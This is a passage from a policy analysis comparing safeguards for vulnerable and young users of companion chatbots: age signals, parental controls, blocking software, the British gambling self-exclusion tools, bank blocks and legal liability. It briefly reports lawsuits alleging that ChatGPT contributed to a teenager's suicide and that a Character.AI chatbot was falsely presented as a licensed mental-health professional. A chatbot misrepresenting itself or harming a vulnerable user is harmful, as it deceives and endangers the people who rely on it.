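An age signal could make a new service safer for a teenager who moves to it, though it does not prevent the move. In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots handled emotional dependence much better when they had the user's age range and instructions to match. If apps responded to the signal as well as those chatbots responded to instructions, a teenager who moved would keep most of this benefit.

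The signal requires much less personal information than an identity check, because apps learn only an age bracket. But nobody checks the entered age, so a teenager who sets up their own phone can claim to be an adult. A child can also borrow a parent's device. Because the signal is intended for apps, it may not reach a companion site that the user opens in a browser.

ITIF prefers a simpler "child flag", which parents could switch on when they set up a device. Websites and apps with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block the child. Adults would not have to state their age, but the flag would protect only children whose parents switched it on. Neither version would help vulnerable adults.

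### Parental controls and blocking software

Time limits show why controls on the device can work better than rules for each service. If every chatbot allows a child one hour a day, a child who uses four chatbots can still use them for four hours. ITIF adds that children can get more time by opening several accounts with the same service or by using a friend's. A limit on the phone can cover all chatbot apps together, however many accounts the child has.

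Parents can already block apps or set such limits on most phones and tablets. This lowers the substitution rate (s) because the obvious alternatives stop working too, as they did for the teenager Langdon when his tablet broke. But parents have to know which apps to include, and the controls do not apply when the child uses a school computer or a friend's phone.

Adults can install blocking software for themselves. It could block a list of companion apps and websites, including small or foreign ones that would ignore a self-exclusion register, but someone would have to add new sites constantly. Like a register, the software could block a general-purpose chatbot completely but could not easily block only its use for companionship.

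### The British experience of combining tools

Blocking software has a longer history in gambling. In Britain, the TalkBanStop partnership combines three services. GamCare, a charity, runs a helpline. GAMSTOP excludes people from licensed gambling websites. Gamban is software that blocks gambling sites and apps worldwide for six months to five years.

GAMSTOP works on any device but does not cover unlicensed gambling sites. Gamban blocks unlicensed sites too, but only on devices where the person has installed it. Someone who uses both would need an unlicensed site and an unprotected device to gamble online, or a way past one of the tools.

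In a June evaluation by TalkBanStop (2026), 68% of 55 users in an online group session said that using more than one of the services made it "much easier" to reduce their gambling, and another 20% said it made it a bit easier. Just over half strongly agreed that combining the tools with support had changed their behaviour.

This is weak evidence of how well the combination works. The partnership published the evaluation itself, although the market research company Kantar ran the session. The Gambling Commission had funded the original pilot in 2020. The 68% is about 37 people, all of whom had claimed a free copy of Gamban through the partnership. People who had given up on the tools were probably less likely to attend. The evaluation had no comparison group, and participants judged their own progress.

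According to the helpline's records, its advisers sent callers 13,015 links to the free blocking software in 2023–24, and 71% of the links led to a sign-up. The share fell to 53% the following year and was 59% in the part of 2025–26 covered by the evaluation. The evaluation suggests that changes to the sign-up process may explain the fall. Many of these callers did not sign up even though they had asked for help, so many users whom a chatbot refers to blocking software will probably not sign up either.

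Participants also described ways around the tools, including offshore sites, cryptocurrency and betting in person. Some said they could remove the software from certain devices. Others had trouble installing it or proving their identity to GAMSTOP. Participants aged 18 to 29 were more likely to start with Gamban and register with GAMSTOP afterwards. If young chatbot users are similar, they may prefer to block a service on their own device before joining a register.

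### Bank blocks

Many British banks let customers block gambling payments. The bank recognises these payments by a code that identifies the type of business, so the block can work across many operators, including some that ignore GAMSTOP. TalkBanStop recommends bank blocks as an additional protection, but its evaluation has no data on how much they reduce gambling. Customers can get round the blocks by paying in cryptocurrency.

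A similar block would be less useful for chatbots because many are free. Companion services also appear to have no separate payment code, and if a user subscribes through an app store, the bank may see only a payment to the store. App stores could offer their own block, since they know which app the money is for.

### Liability

Lawsuits give providers another reason to protect vulnerable users. If a company has to pay for harm its chatbot causes, preventing the harm may become cheaper than allowing it. This could lower r where courts can hold providers liable, without a regulator having to specify every safeguard in advance.

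Families and state governments have both sued chatbot companies. Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT was to blame for his death. In May 2026, Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit against Character.AI. According to ITIF, the state alleges the company falsely labelled a chatbot as a licensed mental-health professional.

Fraser and colleagues note that private lawsuits are slow, expensive and painful. Proving that a chatbot caused a suicide is also difficult when the person had other problems. A state can afford a long case more easily than a grieving family can, and it can seek changes that protect everyone.

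Liability can also encourage companies to ban suicidal users. A company is usually responsible for what its own chatbot does, not for what happens after a user leaves, so a ban could reduce its legal risk even if the user then moved to a more dangerous service. A law could discourage this by requiring providers to offer crisis help before they restrict anyone, and by not treating a ban as proof that they acted responsibly.

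Small companies may have little to fear from a lawsuit. A developer with few assets, or one based abroad, may never pay a judgment. If a developer goes bankrupt, injured users can end up competing with other creditors for whatever money remains. Liability is therefore likely to improve large chatbots more than the fringe services some restricted users turn to.

### How the measures compare

| Measure | Coverage | Personal data needed | Ease of evasion | Readiness in late 2026 |
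|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design rules for all users | Every service within the law's reach | Little | Easy, by using a service that ignores the law | Partly in force, mainly for crisis referral |
| Age limits set by law | Minors on covered services | An age estimate or proof of age from many users | Moderate, depending on the age check | In force in Australia for some services, proposed in Congress |
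| Shared tests and crisis services | Providers that take part, though testers can include others | None for tests, little for referrals | Easy, by choosing a service that does not take part | Suitable tests exist, but no common standard |
| Conditions set by model developers | Apps that use the developer's model | Little, unless the conditions include age checks | Easy for apps that can change models | Possible now, but not coordinated |
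| Age signals | Minors using apps on a correctly set-up device | An age bracket | Easy with a false age or an adult's device | California's Act starts in January 2027 |
| Parental controls | Chosen apps on the child's device | Little beyond the family's own settings | Easy with another device | Available now |
| Blocking software | Listed services on protected devices | Little | Easy with another device, harder on a protected one | Established for gambling, less suited to general-purpose chatbots |
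| Bank blocks | Paid services | Payment records the bank already holds | Easy with free chat or another payment method | Established for gambling, with no clear equivalent for chatbots |
| Liability | Providers that courts can reach and that can pay | Evidence about the people harmed | Easy, by using a company beyond the courts' reach | Already in use, through lawsuits by families and at least one state |
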